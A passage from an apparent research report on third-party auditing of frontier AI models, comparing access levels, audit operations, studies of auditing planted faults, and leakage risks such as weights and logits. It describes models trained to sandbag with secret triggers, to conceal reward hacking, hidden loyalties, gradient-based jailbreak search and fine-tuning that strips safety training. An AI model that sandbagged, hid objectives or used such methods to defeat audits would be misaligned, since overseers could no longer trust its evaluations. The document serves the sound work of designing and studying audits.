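
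### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer could offer tiers of access as chip makers do, with basic queries for everyone and deeper functions for approved evaluators. But chip standards mostly provide for two parties, the maker and the buyer, and the maker keeps the deepest access. An outside evaluator needs more access than a customer but less than the developer has. Authentication suits this better than undocumented functions, because the developer can give each evaluator a separate key with its own permissions and cancel it after the audit.

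Under IEEE 1500, the supplier of a core can provide a test without revealing the design, but the supplier writes that test. In an AI audit, the evaluator would have to write it instead. If AI developers wrote the tests for their own models, evaluators would be like the chip buyer who cannot check the fault coverage. With a standard interface, the evaluator could write the test and the developer's software could translate it for a particular model, just as a chip buyer's software adapts a protocol without changing the test patterns.

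Developers should also plan for attacks on the interface before they build it. Each value from the DES chip was ordinary test data, and the key emerged only when the researchers combined several values with public knowledge of the cipher. A review that approved the interface one function at a time could easily have missed this. AI developers can fix such a problem more easily than a chip maker can, because they can change the software on their own servers, while a chip maker cannot recall every chip it has sold. But they cannot use a dummy key as chip makers do, because a circuit can be tested without its real secret, whereas a model's weights are both the secret and the thing the evaluator needs to test.

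## What an evaluator can query, read and change in an AI model

JTAG defines a handful of operations and exactly what each one does. AI developers and evaluators have not agreed on a similar list, although researchers have proposed several since 2022. Researchers already use the proposed operations on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Sending prompts and choosing versions

The simplest operation is sampling, which means sending a prompt and getting text back. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish sampling from typing into a chat window, because a program can send thousands of prompts unattended. Sampling is enough for tests that score a model's answers to set questions, for attacks that people write by hand, and for transfer attacks, in which an evaluator uses the internals of a public model to build an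 attack and then tries it on a closed one.

Sampling controls change how the software picks each token. The best known is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the software computes the probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(n)/T)]

With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the third token has a 9% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 19% at 2 and under 2% at 0.5. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour can raise the temperature to see more of it. But the results are a poor guide to how often users would see it at the product's normal temperature, so the evaluator needs to know that temperature too.

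An interface can also return the raw chain of thought instead of a summary. When a model fails a dangerous task, the reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge, refused or deliberately underperformed. This is useful only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the model computed. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions are often unfaithful.

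Another setting switches off the safety filters. The evaluator sends the same prompts with the filters on and then off, and compares the responses to see how much the filters block. A more detailed version also returns each filter's response to a prompt, which could reveal near misses if the response includes a score. The most extensive version lets the evaluator send text straight to a filter without running the model.

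The evaluator may also want to choose which version of the model to query. A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so testing it gives a better idea of the model's knowledge. Checkpoints, copies that the developer saved during training, show when an ability appeared. Bucknall and Trager add model families, sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size. These help an evaluator work out what causes an ability and whether a larger model is likely to have more of it.

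Log-probabilities are more useful if the evaluator can supply the answer as well as the question. The interface then returns the log-probability of each token in that answer, and these add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a 50% chance. The full answer has a chance of about one in a million, so an evaluator would need roughly a million samples to see it once, but could measure its probability with a single scoring request. The model could word the same content in many other ways, so this figure understates the chance of it producing that content. Scoring also makes capability tests less noisy, because the evaluator sees how much probability the model gave the right answer, rather than only whether it answered correctly.

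Developers have offered some of this access to ordinary customers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reports that OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logits at each position. With that limit, an evaluator can't see a harmful token ranked sixth or lower.

### Retraining a copy

To fine-tune a model, the evaluator sends the developer a file of prompts with the desired answers, along with settings such as the number of passes through the data. The developer's servers train a copy of the model on the file, which the evaluator can then query. This tests for abilities that the original model has but does not show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning, presumably because the test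 would not work if the developer screened out harmful examples.

In a variant that uses reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies prompts and a way of scoring the answers. The model then learns by trial and error to score well. This suits tasks where the evaluator can recognise success but cannot write an example answer.

Custom training objectives go further. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which in ordinary fine-tuning measures how improbable the model finds the desired answers. With a custom objective, the evaluator also sends its own formula for the loss, for example

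L = L(answers) + λ × L(extra)

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. That term might penalise the copy for changing its answers to everyday questions, so that training removes its refusals and leaves its other abilities alone. An evaluator could use this to search for hidden behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning misses or damages. The developer has to run a formula that an outsider wrote, which makes this harder to offer safely than a file upload.

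### Reading and changing the internals

To read activations, the evaluator sends a prompt and names a layer and a position in the text, and the interface returns the numbers at that point. The evaluator has to be selective because a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per token in each layer would produce a billion numbers for a 1,000-token prompt.

Evaluators usually interpret activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An evaluator could try to train a probe to tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe succeeds, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a large set of answers that look even-handed, although the probes may have failed because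 they were poorly designed or trained.

According to Bucknall and Trager, a researcher may not need to see the activations to train a probe on them. The developer's servers could train the probe and return only its accuracy. This would suit an audit interface well, since the developer would disclose far less information.

To request gradients, the evaluator sends a prompt and a target, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to a harmful request. The interface returns a number for each part of the input, which an attack program can use to choose promising word replacements. The program tries these, keeps the best one and repeats the process, often ending with a string of gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. The interface could also return gradients for the weights, which some research on robustness needs, but it would then have to return one number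 for every weight in the model.

Changing activations lets an evaluator test which parts of a model's computation cause a behaviour. The evaluator sends a prompt, a location and either new values or an instruction such as "set these to zero", and the interface returns the text that the altered computation produces. In a common method called patching, the evaluator copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose the model answers a harmless chemistry question and refuses a dangerous one. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second makes the refusal disappear, that layer carries something the refusal depends on. Evaluators can also search for activation changes that bring out harmful behaviour, a method researchers call a latent-space attack.

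Reading and changing activations correspond to observability and controllability in chip testing. An evaluator can have one without the other. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can learn something by zeroing part of a model without seeing the original values.

### How the proposals sort these operations

The proposals share an idea that Toby Shevlane set out in 2022 and called "structured access". Shevlane defines it, in words that Bucknall and Trager quote, as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to stop the user from doing harm with the system and from escaping the controls by modifying or copying it. These controls suit ordinary users better than evaluators, who often need to modify a model to remove its restrictions. An audit interface would have to confine those modifications to a temporary copy.

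To find out what access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying, and background information and materials. They found that sampling was enough for many evaluations, while research into how models work internally needed almost every kind. They recommend "minimally sufficient access", which gives researchers what their project requires and no more. Their proposed research API offers logits, sampling controls, fine-tuning, model families, stable versions and more information about the model. It doesn't let researchers read or change the model's internals, because in 2023 Bucknall and Trager considered this too sensitive to offer while the methods that use it were immature.

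A few months later, Casper and colleagues instead proposed giving auditors de facto white-box access through an API. The API would accept the auditor's own programs, so it would not need a fixed set of operations. They admit that nobody yet knows how to make such an API comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once.

Charnock and colleagues group the operations into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

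Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted these labels. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Their table divides access by what the evaluator touches:

- queries and outputs
- reading internals
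- changing internals
- configuration, such as system prompts
- training and evaluation data
- the surrounding tools and software
- the computing hardware

They then assign parts of each type to AL1, AL2 or AL3, and a separate matrix rates the security risks.

The next table shows where each operation falls in the proposals that use black-, grey- and white-box categories or numbered levels. For Casper and colleagues, "white-box" includes de facto white-box access.

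| Operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Black-box | Black-box, AL1 | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | AL2 |
| Filters off | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | Unclear |
| Helpful-only models, checkpoints | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | Not listed |
| Sampling controls | Not listed | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
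| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
| Logits | Not listed | Grey-box, but AL3 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on own data | White-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
| Reading some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box, but AL3 | AL2 |
| Gradients | White-box | White-box, AL3 | AL3 |
| Changing activations | White-box | White-box, AL3 | AL3 |
| Custom training objectives | Not listed separately | White-box, AL3 | Not listed |
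| Reading the weights | White-box | Not listed | AL3 |

Some of these differences would matter in a contract. A developer that promised AL1 access would owe the evaluator both the raw chain of thought and the system prompt under Charnock and colleagues' version but neither under Hurel and colleagues', even though the second version takes its labels from the first.

The most serious difference is that Hurel and colleagues' AL3 includes reading the weights, while Charnock and colleagues' AL3 gives full access to activations, gradients and logits but does not mention the weights. A developer could provide the second version without letting the weights leave its servers, so it could reasonably accept that version and refuse the first on security grounds.

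Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it lets an evaluator change a model's weights without seeing them. Casper and colleagues call it white-box, but note that OpenAI was already offering it for GPT-3.5 through an API, so the label is a poor guide to how hard an operation is to provide.

The placement of logits looks like a slip. Charnock and colleagues list logits as grey-box in their overview, but they appear in the access levels only at AL3, one level above log-probabilities. The two are nearly the same thing:

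log p(i) = z(i) − log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))]

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become log-probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so the gaps between them stay the same. An evaluator who has log-probabilities for every token therefore learns almost nothing more from the logits. Distinguishing between the two kinds of access makes sense only if AL2 covers just the few most likely tokens, and a standard would have to say so.

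### Information and time

Model access is only one of three things that Charnock and colleagues measure. They treat information about the model and the time allowed for the evaluation separately, because a developer can be generous with one and stingy with another. They set out three levels of disclosure for four kinds of information. (Dual-use topics are those with both peaceful and harmful applications.)

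| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics, dual-use topics, the model's intended behaviour | Share of dual-use data, estimates of how much got past the filters | Detailed breakdown, methods of selecting and generating data, controlled searches |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
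| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports, transcripts of attacks |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design of the filters, thresholds, error rates | Direct access to filters, data used to train refusals |

The access levels don't follow this table exactly. AL2 is meant to provide substantial information, but its training-data entry is the same as AL1's because Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more. AL1 already includes the design of the filters, which the table counts as substantial information. The levels partly describe what companies were doing in January 2026, so they will become outdated as practice changes.

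Good access to a model can be much less useful when evaluators lack information about it. Fine-tuning, for example, needs carefully chosen settings, which Casper and colleagues note can take weeks or months of testing to find. An evaluator without the developer's settings may get a poor result and wrongly conclude that the model has no dormant ability. Missing information can also lead researchers to misinterpret a sound experiment. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, and learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

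Time limits how much evaluators can do with their access to a model and the information they get about it. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more than 20 for AL3. They think evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious problems, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum. If each fine-tuning attempt takes two days to prepare, run and check, five attempts would fill the ten days and leave no time for other work. A developer could also hand over thousands of pages of internal reports in the same period, knowing that nobody would have time to read them.

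A developer can make up for some gaps in an evaluator's access, time or information by providing more of the others. Log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of samples a test needs, and good documentation saves the evaluator from rediscovering what the developer already knows. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the three are not true substitutes. A backdoor may be very hard to find by querying the model, even with the full training data.

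### An example: testing for dangerous biological help

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists write 200 questions with known answers about the difficult steps. The scores below are invented, but the operations come from Charnock and colleagues' lists.

At AL1, the evaluator puts the questions to several versions of the model. The release version answers 10% correctly with its filters on and 30% with them off, and the helpful-only version answers 55%. The filters therefore hide 20 percentage points of ability, and the refusal training hides another 25. The raw chain of thought helps the evaluator separate the remaining wrong answers into honest mistakes and ones where the model may have held back. The evaluator also learns which dual-use topics were in the training data, and so where to add questions. The 55% score is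 still a lower bound, because better prompts might have raised it.

At AL2, the evaluator uses log-probabilities to score the correct answers and finds that many were the model's close second choice. It then fine-tunes a copy on biology questions, and the score rises to 70%. Fine-tuning could have brought out knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. To tell these apart, the evaluator can train on some topics and test on others. The filters' responses show which dangerous requests they failed to flag, and the developer's description of its methods shows which tests the developer never ran.

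At AL3, the evaluator can look for knowledge in the model that its answers don't reveal. It trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones in ordinary biology, then applies the probe to the dangerous topics. If the probe is right 90% of the time and the model's own answers only 70%, the model may contain knowledge that is missing from its answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, since guessing gets half of all true-or-false statements right. The evaluator can also suppress the activations linked to refusal and ask the questions again, or use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the finished product's safeguards. It can use the developer's full test reports to check whether the developer got the same results and reported them fairly.

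Even with AL3, part of the question remains open, because a model can answer questions correctly without helping a person succeed. Evaluators measure that help with what Hurel and colleagues call human uplift evaluations, which assess how malicious actors could use a model for harmful tasks in real life. A study with human volunteers would mostly need ordinary sampling, a helpful-only model and a lot of time, and access to gradients would add very little.

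### Fixed levels or access matched to each question

Fixed levels give some evaluators functions they don't need, and every unnecessary function is another way for secrets to leak. The uplift study, for example, needs only shallow access to the model but more time than AL1 guarantees, while an evaluator training a probe needs activations but not custom training objectives. Harrington and Vermeulen likewise argue that the right access depends on the research. Someone testing a chatbot's defences may only need to send prompts, but a child-safety researcher may need to examine the training data.

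To match access to each question, someone has to decide what the question requires. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, independent of the company's own research, that would weigh each project's drawbacks and benefits. In practice the developer has usually decided. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies could favour research that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat. In 2024, OpenAI took four to six weeks to review applications for subsidised API access. A similar delay would last as long as the whole 20-day evaluation, and the evaluator might have to apply again after finding something unexpected in the second week.

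The minimum access evaluators need is also hard to establish from past research. The published evaluations that Bucknall and Trager reviewed rarely used more than sampling and model families, but researchers can only publish work that their access allowed. Seven of the 12 people they interviewed, all of them at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they could pursue. Counting the methods in published papers will therefore tend to underestimate what evaluators need.

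The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Charnock and colleagues describe their categories as a menu and say that companies need not offer the same level of access for everything. Hurel and colleagues recommend both defining a shared set of levels and specifying the access each type of evaluation requires. The remaining dispute is mostly about who chooses from the menu and when.

A chip standard separates these decisions by requiring every compliant chip to have certain test instructions, whether or not a particular tester uses them. Levels could work the same way for AI. Each level would fix which operations a developer must build and test in advance, while the permissions for each audit would cover only what that audit needs. An evaluator who found something strange could then ask for one more permission instead of waiting for the developer to build a new function. If the developer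 objected to the request, the objection could be adjudicated through a process like the one Casper and colleagues propose.

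## What deeper access finds that queries alone miss

Arguments for deeper access often mix three separate claims: that it permits more tests, finds more faults, and justifies more confidence in a model that passes. It certainly permits more tests, since nobody can read activations or fine-tune a model through a chat window. The evidence that it finds more faults is fairly strong for fine-tuning, modest for gradients, and weak for tools that read activations, which well-designed queries often match or beat. There is much less evidence on whether it justifies more confidence, because few studies have measured how often these tests raise false alarms.

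To score a test, researchers need to know the right answer. Most of these experiments therefore use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. An auditor who has not been told about the fault then looks for it.

### What log-probabilities add to sampling

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with the word "Sure". An evaluator who draws 1,000 replies will usually see no such reply. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

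If p is the true probability, the typical error of an estimate from n samples, as a share of p, is

√[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

If a model outputs "Sure" with probability 1/10,000, estimating that probability to within a 10% relative error takes about a million samples. An interface that returns the log-probability of "Sure" gives the answer in one query, as −9.21, the natural logarithm of 0.0001.

Log-probabilities help evaluators find rare behaviour when a single token or a fixed sentence defines it. They help much less when only rare prompts trigger the behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 always triggers it, an evaluator who tries 1,000 random prompts will usually miss it, and the log-probabilities for the other prompts may look normal.

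*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting each one into a chain of likelier steps. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance can be split into four steps with a 1 in 10 chance each, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate the chance of each step. Some of the paper's results come from a single-layer model, so the method may be a long way from use on a commercial system.

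### Fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompts miss

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Each version had gone through one of eight procedures meant to erase hazardous biology knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge with five tests that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

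The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After the most successful procedure for erasing that knowledge, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input-only test raised the score to 28%, so an evaluator limited to queries would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best test that altered the model raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input-only test. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private input-only attack on 60 versions. The UK AI Security Institute supplied that attack, and most of the research team could not see it.

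Che and colleagues also tried to predict how much the strongest input-only attack would recover from each version. With four test results as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 using input-only tests and 0.83 when they added tests that altered the model. Squaring these correlations shows that input-only tests explained more than half of the variation, about 59%, and that adding the other tests raised this to about 69%, which is a useful gain.

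All 65 versions came from the same model, so other models may behave differently. The fine-tuning data also included biology papers, which may have taught the model new information as well as uncovering what it already knew. If a developer doesn't let customers fine-tune a model, the 66% measures the knowledge that remains inside it, which may be far more than a customer could extract.

Fine-tuning also helped, though not enough, when researchers built models to hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another team to audit. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests, unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors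 spent 160 person-hours using queries and activation probes, then another 80 with fine-tuning allowed. The table gives the probability the auditors assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | With queries and probes | With fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
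| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. In its first report, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers did not look deliberate. Training it on a single correct solution to a test restored its full performance on that test. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it.

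Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. It also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. Yew was just a small model padded with layers that did nothing, but it looked suspicious because the auditors expected better performance from a model of its apparent size. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates because they had only one auditing team and so few models.

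A newer method turns fine-tuning into a detector. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need only this small change to show it openly. They measure this as

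R = (score after training a share of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

In one experiment, ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from matched models without them, but limited fine-tuning distinguished every pair. The method also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted, the open model Qwen3.6-35B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive prompt search had never elicited from the model.

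With this method, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it, which would be an advantage over queries. However, Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A developer could support the method by adding one setting, the share of weights to update, to an ordinary fine-tuning service.

### Searching for planted behaviour

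In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which human teams with different kinds of access searched a model for a planted objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work, and further training had taught the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This shows that a skilled team can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The same people also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

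AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

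The three best tools used only queries. In each case, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts, and the target model then continued raw text (58.0% success), wrote the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), or continued an answer whose opening words were already written (51.6%). When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which changed activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3% because models often confessed to faults they did not have,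 which led the agent to pursue false leads.

The agent, Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into features with readable labels) found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

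The winning tools also had to write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's next message, which many public chat services don't allow. A developer could add both functions to an audit interface without exposing activations or weights, and on this evidence they should be among the first it adds.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of model that had learned to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Supplying the start of the model's answer, or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, let an AI auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Reading the model's internals helped less. But queries can also fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), query-only audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors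 knew whom it favoured, while a check of the training data flagged it.

### When internals help

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on when each kind of access works best, in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some were trained to explain them falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

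| Information given to the agent | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and the best gradient method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

When a model explained its decisions truthfully, asking for those explanations worked at least as well as examining its internals. When the explanations were false, they did more harm than good, and access to gradients added almost four points. With only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, the advantage of gradients over decisions alone grew to about ten points in the settings without truthful explanations. Gradient access may therefore be most valuable to evaluators who can make only a few queries.

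Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected which facts had affected the decision. The other internal tools added nothing reliable, and their readouts mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

Queries work best on simple systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model used only queries to build imitations of small medical prediction models, and these reproduced about 98% of the variation in the originals' outputs. The original models take a fixed set of variables, so a tester can cover the possible inputs fairly well, which is impossible with a model that accepts any text.

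### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be easier to see in a model's activations than one that arises naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour on prompts from real users. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. Two parameter names had misled it, since changing them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30.

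They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a behaviour. Three tools that read activations, all successful in earlier auditing games, did not improve its predictions. The result held for two target models and with agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. Tools that read activations tend to detect both the cause and the behaviour without showing that one led to the other. This counts against those tools, but it is little evidence about fine-tuning or changing activations, which the experiment excluded. The researchers also chose behaviours whose causes a prompt edit could reveal, which favours queries. Internal tools may still be needed for questions that no prompt edit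 can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

Even among planted faults, the results depend on how researchers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with seven training methods and found that more realistic training often made the behaviour harder to read from the models' internals. Cywiński and colleagues had met the same problem in an early version of their work, where internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding a secret word until the team mixed ordinary conversations into the training data.

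The bias can also run the other way. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities, which can make internal tools look worse. Among 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words did better on models that kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The published scores for internal tools could therefore be too high or too low.

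Queries have also worked well for describing how two models differ, a task with no single right answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model described the differences about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### How much a clean result is worth

Unlike chip testers, AI evaluators have no list of possible faults, so they can't calculate what share of those faults a test would catch. They have to use the test's success rate at finding deliberately planted faults as a proxy.

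Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden behaviour. If a test catches such behaviour with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and tests catch such behaviours at AuditBench's success rates. A clean result from ordinary chat would lower that chance to 6.7%, and one from the best query tool would lower it to 4.5%. On the benchmark's hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, a clean result would lower it only to 8%. Lowering it to 1% would take a test that catches about 91% of hidden behaviours.

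Even these figures overstate how well auditing works. AuditBench's agent always made ten guesses, so it would have accused even a sound model of something. Taylor and colleagues did include three sound models, and their auditors wrongly suspected all three at first and two at the end.

Deeper access justifies more confidence about the limits of a model's abilities than about its hidden objectives. In Che and colleagues' experiment, input-only tests rarely recovered more of a model's abilities than fine-tuning did. If well-chosen fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, an evaluator has good reason to think that prompts will fail too, at least for models and tests like theirs. Evaluators have no comparable basis for concluding that a model lacks hidden objectives.

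Evaluators also need a way to check their tools. In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the auditors gave them little weight because they could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else. A developer could supply versions of its model with and without planted faults, so that evaluators could measure missed faults and false alarms before the audit.

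## What test access can leak and how to limit it

Deeper access gives an evaluator more to leak, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer has five main things to lose:

- Weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.
- Architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. This helps a competitor estimate how big the model is.
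- Training methods, including the choice of data. A competitor could use these to build a similar model without copying any weights.
- Capabilities. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers.
- Details of the safeguards, such as which dangerous requests the filters miss.

An evaluator could also misuse the model directly. Charnock and colleagues give the example of using a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. They think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, but point out that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

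### How RUSI rates the risks

In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues sort the risks of outside access into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
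- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the evaluation ends, and an attacker uses it.

They treat weaponisation (using the model to do real harm) as a possible outcome of the other seven risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates combinations of access and risk. The table shows their ratings for four types of access, with a dash where they gave none.

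| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
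| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

A "High" rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is. They are expert judgements informed by workshops, published research and known incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive". Google supported the project, and a company that wanted to restrict access might prefer high ratings, but Hurel and colleagues also recommend that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

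The matrix is too coarse to design an interface from. Reading internals scores High for theft because it includes copying the weights, so an interface that returned only a few activations should score lower. The matrix also has a single row for queries and outputs, which groups final answers, logits and raw chains of thought even though they reveal very different amounts.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

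The best-understood leak comes from logits. A model's last layer takes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and turns it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector is the model's width, which is often a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector h by a fixed table of weights, the matrix W, which has one row for each token:

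z(i) = W(i,1) × h(1) + W(i,2) × h(2) + … + W(i,d) × h(d)

As before, z(i) is the logit of token i, and d is the width.

The example model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. The last three columns show its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
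| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
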